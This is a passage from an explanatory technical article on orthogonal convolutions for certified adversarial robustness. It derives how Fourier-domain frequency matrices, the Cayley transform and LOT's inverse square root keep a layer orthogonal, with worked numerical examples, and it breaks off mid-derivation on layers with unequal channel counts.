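# Orthogonal convolutions built in the Fourier domain with the Cayley transform or an inverse square root

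## What is an orthogonal convolution, and how does it certify robustness?

An orthogonal convolution is a convolutional layer of a neural network that preserves the Euclidean length of every input. Convolutional layers, the main building block of many image classifiers, slide a small array of learned weights, called the kernel, across an image and compute a weighted sum at every position. Researchers use orthogonal convolutions mainly to guarantee robustness against adversarial perturbations, which are changes to an image, often too small to see, that make a classifier give a different answer. If no layer increases the distance between two inputs, a small change to the image changes the network's output scores by no more than the size of that change. The network picks its answer from these scores, so the answer stays the same if the highest score leads the others by a large enough margin.

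*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) compares other ways to get a guarantee. Formal verification runs a solver on the network and the allowed perturbation, but complete verification of ordinary networks is NP-complete, which makes it infeasible for large ones. Randomized smoothing classifies many noisy copies of the image and takes a majority vote, so it needs a lot of computation and its guarantee holds only with a stated probability. A network of length-preserving layers gives a deterministic guarantee from a single pass over the image.

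The hard part is keeping a convolution orthogonal while training changes its weights. *Orthogonalizing Convolutional Layers with the Cayley Transform* (Trockman and Kolter, 2021) uses that transform, a classical matrix formula, and *LOT* (Xu, Li and Li, 2022) uses an inverse matrix square root. Both methods work on the Fourier transform of the kernel.

### The layer as one large matrix

A convolutional layer takes in c_in channels, each an n by n grid of numbers, and returns c_out channels of the same size. A colour photograph has three channels, and deeper layers have dozens. Each output number is a weighted sum of input numbers plus a constant. The constant doesn't affect distances between outputs, so we can ignore it and treat the layer as a linear map. If we write the input as a column of c_in·n² numbers, the layer multiplies it by a matrix C with c_out·n² rows and c_in·n² columns.

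For a 32 by 32 grid with 32 input and 32 output channels, the matrix C has 32,768 rows and as many columns, or more than a billion entries. A 3 by 3 kernel has only 9,216 weights, which repeat throughout C. Nearly all the other entries are zero.

Any matrix sends some set of perpendicular input directions to perpendicular output directions, and its singular values are the factors by which it scales lengths along those input directions. The largest singular value is the most that the matrix can stretch any input. A square matrix C is orthogonal when CᵀC = I, where Cᵀ is the transpose of C and I is the identity, and this holds exactly when all its singular values equal 1. For a layer with as many output as input channels, Trockman and Kolter state the same condition in terms of length: the convolution is orthogonal if and only if ‖conv(X)‖ = ‖X‖ for every input X, where ‖X‖ is the square root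 of the sum of all squared entries.

When the numbers of input and output channels differ, C is not square and can only be semi-orthogonal, meaning that CᵀC = I or CCᵀ = I, whichever its shape allows. If the channels increase, ‖CX‖² = XᵀCᵀCX = XᵀX, so the layer preserves every length. If they decrease, some nonzero inputs map to zero, and the layer is only guaranteed not to lengthen any input. In training, the gradient (the signal that tells each weight how to change) passes backwards through the layer by multiplication with Cᵀ, so its length is preserved when the channels decrease and can shrink when they increase.

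| Channels | Condition | Length of the input | Length of the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| equal | CᵀC = CCᵀ = I | preserved | preserved |
| more out than in | CᵀC = I | preserved | preserved or reduced |
| fewer out than in | CCᵀ = I | preserved or reduced | preserved |

### From one layer to a network

A function f is L-Lipschitz if ‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ L‖x − y‖ for all inputs x and y, and the smallest such L is its Lipschitz constant. A 1-Lipschitz function never moves two points further apart. The Lipschitz constant of a linear layer is its largest singular value. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) gives a short proof that every semi-orthogonal matrix has Lipschitz constant 1, whether it has more rows or more columns.

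Lipschitz constants multiply when layers follow one another. If g has constant L₁ and f has constant L₂, then

‖f(g(x)) − f(g(y))‖ ≤ L₂‖g(x) − g(y)‖ ≤ L₂L₁‖x − y‖.

The product is an upper bound that can be loose for ordinary networks, because consecutive layers rarely stretch the same direction most. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, estimated the gap on a small classifier. After ordinary training, their layer-by-layer bound was about 40 times the largest slope they could find in the network. The ratio fell to 1.42 when training took the bound into account. A stack of 1-Lipschitz layers has a product of exactly 1 at any depth.

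The parts between the convolutions must also be 1-Lipschitz. ReLU, a common activation function, meets this limit but discards part of the signal by replacing negative numbers with zero. Networks of orthogonal layers therefore tend to use MaxMin, which only reorders the activations by sorting them in pairs. Designers leave out batch normalization because it can scale its inputs by factors greater than 1.

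A residual connection adds a layer's input to its output. The Lipschitz constant of a sum is at most the sum of the constants, so f(x) + x can have a constant as high as 2 even when f is 1-Lipschitz. Trockman and Kolter therefore use a weighted average, g(x) = αf(x) + (1 − α)x, with a learned α between 0 and 1. Its constant is at most α·1 + (1 − α)·1 = 1. However, the average does not preserve lengths. For example, if f(x) = −x, which is orthogonal, then α = 1/2 turns every input into zero. Li, Haque and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing Gradient Attenuation in Lipschitz Constrained Convolutional Networks*, considered the version with α = 1/2 but left residual connections out of their networks for this reason.

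### The margin certificate

A classifier computes one score per class, called a logit, and predicts the class with the highest logit. The margin is the logit of the correct class minus the highest other logit. Suppose the network is L-Lipschitz and an attacker adds a perturbation of length at most ε to the image.

The logits then change by some vector Δ of length at most Lε. The lead of the correct class t over a rival w changes by Δ_t − Δ_w. For a vector of fixed length, the damage is greatest when the whole change falls on these two logits in equal and opposite shares, so that the correct logit drops by Lε/√2 and the rival's rises by Lε/√2. The lead shrinks by at most the sum of the two, √2Lε. It follows that if

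margin > √2 · L · ε,

no perturbation of length ε or less can change the prediction. Tsuzuku and colleagues proved this for general networks, and Li and colleagues extended the proof to other measures of length. Read the other way, each correctly classified image has a certified radius of margin/(√2L).

With L = 1 and ε = 36/255 (about 0.141), the margin must exceed about 0.200. An image whose correct class scores 0.90 and whose runner-up scores 0.60 has a margin of 0.30 and a certified radius of 0.212, so it passes. If the best available bound on the same network were L = 10, the required margin would be about 2.0 and the image would fail. Multiplying all the logits by ten would not help, because L would grow tenfold too.

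The radius is given in units of 1/255 because pixel values run from 0 to 1 in steps of that size. A perturbation of length 36/255 can change one colour value of one pixel by 36 steps, or all 3,072 values of a 32 by 32 colour image by about two thirds of a step each. These perturbations are small, but the guarantee covers all of them, including those that no known attack would find.

Certified accuracy at radius ε is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly with a margin above √2Lε. The prediction must be correct because, as Brau and colleagues point out, a certificate establishes only that a prediction is stable, and a network that misclassifies an image by a large margin also misclassifies every image within the certified radius. Certified accuracy is a lower bound on true robustness, since an image that fails the margin test may still be classified correctly under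 every perturbation of size up to ε.

CIFAR-10 is a standard set of 32 by 32 photographs in ten classes. The usual radii for it are 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255, which require margins above 0.200, 0.399 and 0.599 for a 1-Lipschitz network. The image in the example above would therefore be certified at the first radius but not at the second.

The training loss has to reward large margins, because a known Lipschitz constant does not produce them by itself. On CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues used a hinge loss that penalizes any image whose margin falls below 0.7071 (√2 × 0.5), the margin needed to certify a radius of 0.5. Trockman and Kolter adopted the same target margin and found that the hinge loss worked better than cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers.

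### Why a bound on the largest singular value is not enough

The certificate needs only L ≤ 1, which one-sided spectral normalization (OSSN) achieves with less computation than orthogonality. OSSN estimates the convolution's largest singular value and divides the kernel by it, which shrinks all the other singular values as well. A layer with singular values 2, 1 and 0.2 ends up with 1, 0.5 and 0.1. If each of ten layers scales a gradient by 0.5, the gradient shrinks to about a thousandth of its original length, and the early layers hardly learn. Li and colleagues call this gradient norm attenuation. The shrinkage also lowers certified accuracy, because a network that shrinks most differences between images can't easily produce large margins, while the certificate is still computed with L = 1.

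Training does not necessarily restore the singular values that normalization shrinks. Li and colleagues give a two-dimensional example in which the best matrix with no singular value above 1 is the identity. Each gradient step adds twice as much to the first diagonal entry as to the second, and normalization then divides both by the larger. The diagonal entries converge to 1 and 0.5, so the matrix never reaches the identity.

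Another shortcut is to orthogonalize the kernel itself, reshaped into a matrix. At each position, a convolution with a k by k kernel multiplies a patch of k²·c_in numbers by this matrix, which has c_out rows and k²·c_in columns. The matrix is small, so standard algorithms can orthogonalize it quickly. But this only prevents the convolution from stretching each patch separately, and the patches overlap. Every pixel belongs to k² of them, so the convolution as a whole can still stretch an input by a factor of up to k.

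A convolution can fail to be orthogonal even when its reshaped kernel is semi-orthogonal. For example, a single-channel 2 by 2 kernel with every entry equal to 1/2 reshapes to a row of four numbers with length 1, which is semi-orthogonal. But the convolution turns an image of constant brightness 1 into one of constant brightness 2, doubling its length, and maps a checkerboard of +1 and −1 to zero. Reshaped kernel orthogonalization (RKO) prevents the doubling by dividing the kernel by its size k, here 2. The constant image then keeps its length and the layer is 1-Lipschitz, but the checkerboard still maps to zero. Tsuzuku and colleagues proved that, in general, the convolution's largest singular value lies between that of the reshaped kernel and a fixed multiple of it. This bound does not keep the smaller singular values away from zero.

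Two other layers that recur in comparisons aim for full orthogonality without using the Fourier transform. Block Convolution Orthogonal Parameterization (BCOP), introduced by Li and colleagues, composes small orthogonal kernels into a larger one. Skew Orthogonal Convolution (SOC), introduced in Singla and Feizi's *Skew Orthogonal Convolutions* (2021), applies the exponential of a convolution whose matrix equals minus its transpose, and approximates that exponential with a truncated series.

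Li and colleagues examined the singular values of one convolutional layer in their larger network. By the end of training, many had fallen to zero with OSSN and RKO, even though OSSN allows orthogonal kernels. BCOP kept all of them at 1 by design. They also compared the layers by estimating the Wasserstein distance between real and generated images, a task where only the expressive power of a 1-Lipschitz network matters. Each estimate is a lower bound, so higher is better. With MaxMin activations, OSSN reached 7.39, RKO 8.95 and BCOP 9.91.

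The benefit of orthogonality is less clear for classification. Trockman and Kolter found RKO only a percentage point or two behind their own orthogonal layer in a network with four convolutional layers. They suggested that preserving gradients might help only in deeper networks, and that tight control of the Lipschitz constant might matter more than orthogonality itself for trading accuracy against robustness.

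## Why does a Fourier transform split a convolution into small matrices?

Checking whether a convolution is orthogonal means finding all the singular values of its matrix C, which is far too large to decompose at every training step. The Fourier transform breaks this into smaller problems by writing an image as a sum of waves of different frequencies. A convolution with wrap-around edges turns each wave into a wave of the same frequency, so it acts on each frequency separately, through a matrix whose size depends only on the number of channels.

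### One channel

Take a signal x of n numbers in a single channel, and a kernel k with zeros added to bring it to length n. A circular convolution computes

y_r = Σ_p k_p x_{r−p},

where p runs from 0 to n − 1 and positions wrap round, so that position −1 means position n − 1. For n = 4 the rows of its matrix are (k₀, k₃, k₂, k₁), (k₁, k₀, k₃, k₂), (k₂, k₁, k₀, k₃) and (k₃, k₂, k₁, k₀). Each row is the row above moved one place to the right, with the last entry returning to the front. Mathematicians call such a matrix circulant.

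The kernel (0, 1/2, 0, 0) will be a running example. It moves every number one place to the right and halves it, so the signal (8, 4, 2, 6) becomes (3, 4, 2, 1). This halves the signal's length, from √120 to √30.

Now feed the convolution a wave. For each frequency u from 0 to n − 1, let f_u be the signal with entries e^{2πiur/n}, where i is the square root of −1. These entries are complex numbers at distance 1 from zero, and they go round the unit circle u times as r runs along the signal. The convolution gives

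Σ_p k_p e^{2πiu(r−p)/n} = (Σ_p k_p e^{−2πiup/n}) · e^{2πiur/n}.

The sum in brackets does not depend on the position r, so the output is the same wave multiplied by one complex number, k̂_u, the discrete Fourier transform of the kernel at frequency u. The modulus of k̂_u (its distance from zero) scales the wave, and its angle shifts the wave along the signal. This step requires the wrap-around because, with zeros beyond the edges, the sums near the border would leave out part of the wave.

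| Frequency u | Wave f_u | k̂_u for the kernel (0, 1/2, 0, 0) | Modulus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 1, 1, 1) | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1 | (1, i, −1, −i) | −i/2 | 1/2 |
| 2 | (1, −1, 1, −1) | −1/2 | 1/2 |
| 3 | (1, −i, −1, i) | i/2 | 1/2 |

The n waves are perpendicular to each other and each has length √n. If we divide them by √n and use them as the columns of a matrix Q, then Q is unitary and

C = Q · diag(k̂_0, …, k̂_{n−1}) · Q*,

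where Q* is the conjugate transpose of Q. Multiplying by a unitary matrix changes no lengths, so the singular values of C are the moduli |k̂_u|. A single-channel circular convolution is orthogonal exactly when all of them equal 1. In the example they all equal 1/2, so the layer halves the length of every input and is not orthogonal.

Images need a pair of frequencies (u, v), one for each direction, and the transform becomes

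k̂_{u,v} = Σ_{p,q} k_{p,q} e^{−2πi(up+vq)/n}.

For the 2 by 2 kernel with every entry equal to 1/2, the modulus is 2·|cos(πu/n)·cos(πv/n)|. This is 2 at u = v = 0, which is why the convolution doubles an image of constant brightness, and 0 at u = v = n/2, which is why the checkerboard disappears. On a 32 by 32 grid, the modulus is 0 whenever u or v is 16, so the convolution maps the waves at 63 of the 1,024 frequencies to zero.

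Authors differ on the constant in front of the transform. Trockman and Kolter's published code does not scale the kernel's transform, as in the formulas above. Their paper divides by √n in each direction, but its formula for the product at each frequency omits the factor this convention requires, which is √n for a signal and n for an n by n image. In the running example, dividing by √4 would give four values of modulus 1/4, although the layer halves lengths.

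### Many channels

With several channels, each offset (p, q) in the kernel has a whole matrix of weights K_{p,q}, with c_out rows and c_in columns. The same sum as before now gives a matrix for each frequency:

K̂_{u,v} = Σ_{p,q} K_{p,q} e^{−2πi(up+vq)/n}.

This is the frequency matrix K̂_{u,v}. If the input is a wave at frequency (u, v) whose strengths in the different channels form a vector a, the convolution returns the same wave with strengths K̂_{u,v}a. So the convolution can mix channels, but it can't move anything from one frequency to another. *LFA applied to CNNs* (van Betteray, Rottmann and Kahl, 2025) derives the result this way.

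Sedghi, Gupta and Long (2018), in *The Singular Values of Convolutional Layers*, reach the same result by rearranging the large matrix C. They first divide C into blocks, one for each pair of an output and an input channel. Each block is the n² by n² matrix of a single-channel convolution. The waves depend only on the size of the grid, so the same matrix Q makes every block diagonal. After this change, the output at a given frequency depends only on the input channels at that frequency. If we then sort the rows and columns by frequency instead of by channel, the nonzero entries gather into n² separate blocks along the diagonal, and these blocks are the frequency matrices. Sorting only permutes the entries of a vector, so it changes no lengths either. Altogether,

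C = U_out · D · U_in*,

where U_out and U_in are unitary and D has the frequency matrices along its diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

For a layer with 32 channels on a 32 by 32 grid, the Fourier transform replaces C, a 32,768 by 32,768 matrix, with 1,024 matrices that are each 32 by 32. Together, these smaller matrices have about a million entries, roughly a thousandth as many as C.

Li and colleagues illustrate orthogonal convolutions with a two-channel layer that leaves the first channel in place and moves the second by one position. Its matrix at frequency u is diagonal, with entries 1 and e^{−2πiu/n}. Both entries have modulus 1 at every frequency, so every frequency matrix is unitary. A 1 by 1 kernel has a single weight matrix and no offsets, so all its frequency matrices are the same.

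Deep learning libraries usually add the offset, using x_{r+p} where the formulas above have x_{r−p}. For a real kernel, this replaces every frequency matrix with its complex conjugate, which has the same singular values. None of the results below depend on which convention is used.

### Orthogonal exactly when every frequency matrix is unitary

The factorization of C gives a short proof. Since C is real, its transpose equals its conjugate transpose, and

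CᵀC = U_in D* U_out* U_out D U_in* = U_in D*D U_in*.

If D*D = I, the right-hand side is U_in U_in* = I, so CᵀC = I. Conversely, if CᵀC = I, multiplying by U_in* on the left and U_in on the right gives D*D = I. Because D is block-diagonal, D*D has diagonal blocks K̂_{u,v}*K̂_{u,v}, and it is the identity exactly when every block is. With equal numbers of input and output channels, this means every frequency matrix is unitary.

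The proof also covers semi-orthogonal convolutions. If the convolution increases the number of channels, the condition is K̂*K̂ = I at each frequency. If it decreases the number of channels, the same argument applied to CCᵀ gives K̂K̂* = I at each frequency.

Sedghi and colleagues proved more generally that the singular values of C are those of all the frequency matrices together, with repeated values counted as often as they occur. Each frequency matrix can be decomposed into its singular values and directions. Directions from different frequencies are perpendicular, so these decompositions combine into one for the whole layer. *Fantastic Four* (2019) gives the same formula for unequal numbers of input and output channels. The layer's Lipschitz constant is the largest singular value at any frequency, so if even one frequency matrix has a singular value of 2, the layer can double the length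 of some input.

The result applies to layers that compute an output at every position. Many networks also use a stride, which shrinks the image by computing outputs only at, for example, every second position. *Existence, Stability and Scalability of Orthogonal Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) reports that no practical algorithm was known for computing all the singular values of a strided layer, and estimates only the largest and smallest. *LOT* imitates a stride of 2 with invertible downsampling, which moves each 2 by 2 block of pixels into four channels, followed by an ordinary convolution. That convolution again has one matrix per frequency. A 32 by 32 grid with 32 channels becomes a 16 by 16 grid with 128 channels, which gives 256 matrices with 128 columns each.

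### Why the final kernel is real

The frequency matrices are complex, but the layer has to return real numbers. In the transform of a real kernel, replacing (u, v) by (−u, −v) only reverses the sign of each exponent. Hence

K̂_{−u,−v} = conj(K̂_{u,v}),

where conj reverses the sign of every imaginary part. Frequencies wrap round like positions, so for n = 4 the opposite of frequency 1 is frequency 3. In the running example these two hold −i/2 and i/2.

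The converse is also true. The inverse transform recovers the kernel as

K_{p,q} = (1/n²) Σ_{u,v} K̂_{u,v} e^{2πi(up+vq)/n}.

If opposite frequencies hold conjugate matrices, their two terms in this sum are conjugates as well, and the imaginary parts cancel.

A method that changes each frequency matrix separately could break this relation. For example, with a single channel and n = 4, it could produce the values (1, i, 1, i). All four have modulus 1, but the kernel's first weight is their average, (1 + i)/2, which is not real.

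The Cayley transform does not cause this problem. Trockman and Kolter compute A = K̂ − K̂* at each frequency and then (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹. Subtraction, multiplication, inversion and the conjugate transpose all give conjugate results from conjugate inputs, so if the matrices at opposite frequencies are conjugate before the transform, they still are afterwards.

LOT computes the polar factor (K̂K̂*)^(−1/2)K̂, so the only additional operation is the inverse square root. When K̂ is invertible, P = K̂K̂* is positive definite, meaning it equals its own conjugate transpose and has only positive eigenvalues. It therefore has exactly one positive definite square root S. The conjugate of S is also positive definite and squares to conj(P), so it is the positive definite square root of conj(P). The polar factor therefore preserves the relation too.

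The *LOT* paper gives a different proof that the kernel is real. If V = JṼJ* for a unitary matrix J, then the polar factor of V is J times the polar factor of Ṽ times J*. When J is the Fourier basis, this means that working frequency by frequency takes less computation but gives the same result as computing the polar factor of the huge real matrix directly. The direct computation would use only real numbers, so the result is real. The same argument works for the Cayley transform, since I − JAJ* = J(I − A)J* and likewise for I + A.

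The relation also roughly halves the work, because the matrix at one frequency determines the matrix at the opposite frequency. On a 32 by 32 grid, four frequencies are their own opposites and the other 1,020 form 510 pairs, which leaves 514 matrices to orthogonalize. The usual Fourier routine for real data returns 544 matrices, 30 of which are redundant.

Both methods follow the same steps. The layer stores an unconstrained real kernel, pads it with zeros to the size of the image and takes its Fourier transform. It then makes each frequency matrix unitary, multiplies the transformed input by these matrices and applies the inverse transform. On the running example, LOT removes the factor of 1/2 and produces the plain shift (0, 1, 0, 0), while the Cayley transform produces a different orthogonal kernel. Even when the stored kernel is small, the orthogonal kernel usually spreads over the whole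 grid.

### Exact singular values and clipping

Sedghi and colleagues worked on controlling singular values in ordinary networks before either method existed. Finding the singular values of C directly takes on the order of n⁶c³ operations for c channels on an n by n grid. Their method transforms the kernel and decomposes the n² frequency matrices, which takes on the order of n²c²(c + log n) operations. For 32 channels on a 32 by 32 grid, that is about 900,000 times fewer, ignoring constant factors. They implemented the computation in two lines of Python and checked it against the singular values of the full matrix.

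Van Betteray and colleagues later reduced the count to n²c³. A small kernel has only a few nonzero weights, so they add up the terms of each frequency matrix directly instead of using the fast Fourier transform. By this count, the reduction is small for wide layers, where c is much larger than log n and the decompositions take most of the time.

Sedghi and colleagues applied their method to a trained residual network and found that it was far from orthogonal. Most of its convolutional layers had at least 10,000 singular values of 1 or more, and the first layer's singular values were much larger than those of the other layers.

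They then used the decomposition to limit the largest singular value during training. At each frequency, they lowered every singular value above a chosen limit to that limit, left the singular vectors unchanged, and transformed back. Of all matrices with no singular value above the limit, the result is the closest to C in the sum of squared differences between entries. It is still a convolution, but its kernel can be as large as the image. To get a small kernel back, they set all weights outside the original k by k window to zero. This can push some singular values above the limit again, so the two steps have to alternate.

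A small case shows how slowly this can converge. With a single channel, n = 4 and a window of two weights, the kernel (1, 1, 0, 0) has singular values 2, √2, 0 and √2. Clipping them at 1 gives the kernel (0.604, 0.604, −0.104, −0.104). Cutting this back to two weights gives (0.604, 0.604, 0, 0), whose largest singular value is 1.207. The largest singular value is 1.104 after a second round and 1.052 after a third, so the excess over 1 halves each time but never reaches zero. The singular value that started at 0 stays at 0, because clipping only lowers singular values.

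Sedghi and colleagues needed only an approximate limit, because they wanted better accuracy on clean images and didn't need a certificate. They ran one round every 100 training steps and relied on the weights changing slowly enough for the rounds to build on each other. On CIFAR-10, a 32-layer residual network without clipping had a test error of 6.2%, and the largest singular values of its convolutional layers were between 2.5 and 2.8. Clipping at 1 lowered the error to 5.5% and clipping at 0.5 lowered it to 5.3%, but clipping at 0.1 raised it to 6.7%.

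They also tried clipping the singular values of the reshaped kernel, which gave the same best accuracy on this one dataset as clipping the exact singular values. With clipping after every step, however, the exact method was faster. It took 11,004 seconds for 10,000 batches, compared with 14,490 for the reshaped kernel, possibly because a graphics processor can decompose many small matrices in parallel.

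A certificate needs a much tighter bound. If ten layers each have a Lipschitz constant of 1.05, their product is about 1.63, which would cut every certified radius by nearly 40%. Making a layer orthogonal also requires raising its small singular values to 1. The alternating procedure can do this if it sets all the singular values to 1 instead of clipping them, but Trockman and Kolter needed about 50 rounds to get close to an orthogonal convolution with a small kernel. Li and colleagues thought the approach took too much computation to train large networks with provable bounds. The Cayley layer and LOT avoid the alternation by using the small kernel only as the trained parameter and allowing the orthogonal kernel to cover the whole grid.

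## How does the Cayley transform make each frequency's matrix unitary?

The Cayley transform is a formula from the 1840s that turns a skew-Hermitian matrix, which equals minus its own conjugate transpose, into a unitary one. Trockman and Kolter apply it separately at every frequency. Let W be the frequency matrix of the stored kernel at one frequency, and assume for now that the layer has as many output as input channels. The layer computes

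A = W − W*,  Q = (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹,

and then uses Q in place of W.

W can be any matrix, so an ordinary optimizer can train the stored kernel without constraints. The layer recomputes Q after each update, with no projection or repair needed. Q depends only on the difference W − W*. Adding a matrix H that equals its own conjugate transpose to W leaves the layer unchanged, because H cancels in the subtraction. Roughly half of the degrees of freedom in W have no effect on Q.

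### Why the inverse exists and Q is unitary

The matrix A is skew-Hermitian because A* = W* − W = −A. For any vector x, the conjugate of the number x*Ax is x*A*x = −x*Ax, so x*Ax is purely imaginary. If x is an eigenvector of A with eigenvalue λ, then x*Ax = λ‖x‖², so λ = iθ for some real θ.

The eigenvalues of I + A are then 1 + iθ. Each has absolute value √(1 + θ²), which is at least 1, so none is zero and I + A is invertible whatever values W takes during training.

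To show that Q is unitary, we compare the lengths that I + A and I − A produce. For any x,

‖(I + A)x‖² = ‖x‖² + x*(A + A*)x + ‖Ax‖² = ‖x‖² + ‖Ax‖²,

because A + A* = 0. Changing the sign of A leaves the right-hand side alone, so ‖(I − A)x‖ has the same value. Now take any vector y and let x = (I + A)⁻¹y. Then Qy = (I − A)x, and

‖Qy‖ = ‖(I − A)x‖ = ‖(I + A)x‖ = ‖y‖.

A square matrix that preserves every length is unitary, which completes the proof. The first identity also shows that I + A never shortens a vector, so its inverse never lengthens one. When a matrix is close to having no inverse, the entries of its inverse can become very large, but this can't happen with I + A.

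Q has the same eigenvectors as A, and it turns each eigenvalue iθ into (1 − iθ)/(1 + iθ). The numerator and denominator are conjugates, so the ratio lies on the unit circle, at the angle −2·arctan θ. For example, θ = 0 gives 1 and θ = 1 gives −i. As θ grows, the ratio approaches −1 but never equals it, so the transform cannot produce orthogonal convolutions whose matrix has an eigenvalue of −1 at some frequency.

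A small example shows how the transform mixes channels. Take two channels and a 1 by 1 kernel whose only nonzero weight, 1/2, goes from the first input channel to the second output channel. With rows separated by semicolons, we get

W = (0, 0; 1/2, 0),  A = (0, −1/2; 1/2, 0),  Q = (0.6, 0.8; −0.8, 0.6).

The columns of Q are perpendicular, and each has length 1 because 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. The stored kernel copies half of one channel into the other and discards the rest, but Q rotates the pair of channels by about 53 degrees.

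Su, Byeon and Huang (2021), in *Scaling-up Diverse Orthogonal Convolutional Networks with a Paraunitary Framework*, build orthogonal convolutions whose matrix is unitary at every real frequency. Signal-processing engineers call this condition paraunitary. To be orthogonal, a circular convolution on an n by n grid has to meet it only at the grid's n² frequencies. Su and colleagues describe the Cayley layer as extending the Cayley transform from single matrices to paraunitary systems. The proof above works for any frequency, so the stored kernel gives unitary matrices on a grid of any size.

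### The algorithm

Algorithm 1 in Trockman and Kolter's paper takes a kernel and an input with c channels on an n by n grid.

1. Pad the kernel with zeros to n by n and take its two-dimensional Fourier transform for every pair of input and output channels. This gives one c by c matrix W per frequency.
2. Take the Fourier transform of each input channel. This gives a vector of c numbers per frequency.
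3. At each frequency, compute A = W − W*.
4. Multiply that frequency's input vector by (I + A)⁻¹ and then by I − A.
5. Apply the inverse Fourier transform to the results and keep the real part.

Steps 3 and 4 process each frequency independently, so a graphics processor can handle all the frequencies in parallel. In exact arithmetic, the imaginary part in step 5 is zero because the matrices at opposite frequencies are complex conjugates. On a computer, it contains only rounding errors.

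The same steps can be written without the Fourier transform. Together, the matrices A represent the convolution C − Cᵀ, where C is the large matrix of the stored kernel. Step 3 is easy, since transposing a convolution only swaps the channels and reverses the kernel. Step 4 is hard because it requires inverting I + C − Cᵀ, which is as large as C. In the Fourier domain, this becomes one small inverse per frequency.

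Trockman and Kolter's published code differs slightly from the algorithm. Because Q depends only on the weights, the code computes it once at each frequency, then multiplies the transforms of all the images in a batch by it. It also uses the Fourier routine for real data, which leaves out most of the redundant frequencies. During training, automatic differentiation carries the gradient back through the inverse to the stored kernel.

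### The running example

The kernel (0, 1/2, 0, 0) moves a signal one place to the right and halves it. With a single channel, the matrices W, A and Q are numbers, and the conjugate transpose is the ordinary conjugate. Subtracting the conjugate from W therefore removes the real part and doubles the imaginary part.

| Frequency u | W | A = W − W* | Q = (1 − A)/(1 + A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |
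| 1 | −i/2 | −i | i |
| 2 | −1/2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | i/2 | i | −i |

At frequency 1, for example, Q is (1 + i)/(1 − i) = i. All four values of Q have modulus 1, so the new convolution is orthogonal. The inverse transform gives its kernel:

- first weight: (1 + i + 1 − i)/4 = 1/2
- second weight: (1 − 1 − 1 − 1)/4 = −1/2
- third weight: (1 − i + 1 + i)/4 = 1/2
- fourth weight: (1 + 1 − 1 + 1)/4 = 1/2

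We can check without using frequencies that the kernel (1/2, −1/2, 1/2, 1/2) gives an orthogonal convolution. The rows of the convolution's matrix are shifted copies of the reversed kernel, so they must have length 1 and be perpendicular to each other. The kernel's squared entries sum to 4 · 1/4 = 1, so each row has length 1. To check that the rows are perpendicular, we compute the kernel's circular autocorrelation, which multiplies the kernel by a shifted copy of itself and sums the products. For a shift of one place, the products are −1/4, −1/4, 1/4 and 1/4, which sum to zero. For two places, they are 1/4, −1/4, 1/4 and −1/4, which also sum to zero. A shift of three places gives the same sum as a shift of one, so all the rows are perpendicular.

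This kernel turns the signal (8, 4, 2, 6) into (4, 2, 6, 8), and both signals have length √120. The output is the input shifted left by one only because this input contains no wave at frequency 2. A left shift would multiply that wave by −1, while Q leaves it unchanged. Q therefore differs from a left shift on the signal (1, 0, 0, 0), which it turns into (1/2, −1/2, 1/2, 1/2).

The stored kernel had one nonzero weight, or tap, and the orthogonal kernel has four. The inverse is responsible for this spread. We can see it by rewriting the transform as

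Q = 2(I + A)⁻¹ − I,

which holds because I − A = 2I − (I + A). In the example, A corresponds to the kernel (0, 1/2, 0, −1/2) and I + A to (1, 1/2, 0, −1/2). The inverse of the latter is (3/4, −1/4, 1/4, 1/4), which has no zeros. Doubling it and subtracting (1, 0, 0, 0) gives the orthogonal kernel again.

### Centring the kernel and setting its scale

The result of the Cayley transform depends on which weight of the kernel sits at offset zero. In terms of the kernel's weights, the subtraction is

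A_p = W_p − (W_{−p})ᵀ,

so it pairs the weights at each offset p with those at the opposite offset −p. If we move the kernel, different weights become partners.

Zero-padding puts the top left corner of the kernel at offset zero. A 3 by 3 kernel then covers offsets 0 to 2 in each direction and its mirror image covers −2 to 0, so the kernel of A spans a 5 by 5 window. If the middle weight is at offset zero instead, both cover offsets −1 to 1, and the kernel of A stays within a 3 by 3 window.

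Trockman and Kolter's code centres the kernel in the Fourier domain. For a k by k kernel with k odd, it multiplies the matrix at frequency (u, v) by

e^{2πi(u+v)s/n}, with s = (k − 1)/2.

For a 3 by 3 kernel, s = 1, and the factor moves every weight back one place along each axis. The factor has modulus 1, so it leaves the singular values of W unchanged. But it shifts the phase of W's complex entries, which changes the part of W that remains after the subtraction.

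The running example treated the first entry of (0, 1/2, 0, 0) as offset zero. If the stored kernel is instead a window of three weights, (0, 1/2, 0), padded with one zero, centring puts the weight 1/2 at offset zero. There it is subtracted from itself, so A is zero at every frequency and the layer becomes the identity, with kernel (1, 0, 0, 0). The same stored numbers give a different orthogonal layer depending on which entry is offset zero. With a single channel, any kernel that is symmetric about its centre, such as a blur, also becomes the identity.

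The size of the weights also affects how far Q turns a wave. For the kernel (0, a, 0, 0), with its first entry at offset zero, A = −2ai at frequency 1, and Q turns the wave by an angle of 2·arctan(2a). This is about 11 degrees for a = 0.05, 90 degrees for a = 0.5, and about 169 degrees for a = 5. Small weights keep the layer close to the identity, and when the weights are already large, increasing them further has little effect on the angle.

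To control this directly, Trockman and Kolter write the weights as gV/‖V‖, where V is now the whole stored kernel and g is a single learned number. Training can then adjust the overall scale through g and the relative sizes of the weights through V. The published code computes the norm after the Fourier transform and starts g at the norm of the initial weights, so the rescaling has no effect before the first update.

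### Unequal numbers of channels

W − W* is defined only for a square matrix, but many layers change the number of channels. If c_out is larger than c_in, we could add columns of zeros to W until it is square, apply the Cayley transform, and keep only the first c_in columns of the result. The columns of a unitary matrix are orthonormal, so the matrix Q of kept columns satisfies Q*Q = I, which is the condition for a semi-orthogonal convolution that increases the number of channels. But this method requires inverting a c_out × c_out matrix, and most of the computation goes into columns that are then discarded.

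Trockman and Kolter obtain the same columns from a smaller inverse. They split W into a square upper part U with c_in rows and a lower part V with the remaining c_out − c_in rows. The padded matrix has the blocks (U, 0; V, 0), and subtracting its conjugate transpose gives

B = (U − U*, −V*; V, 0).

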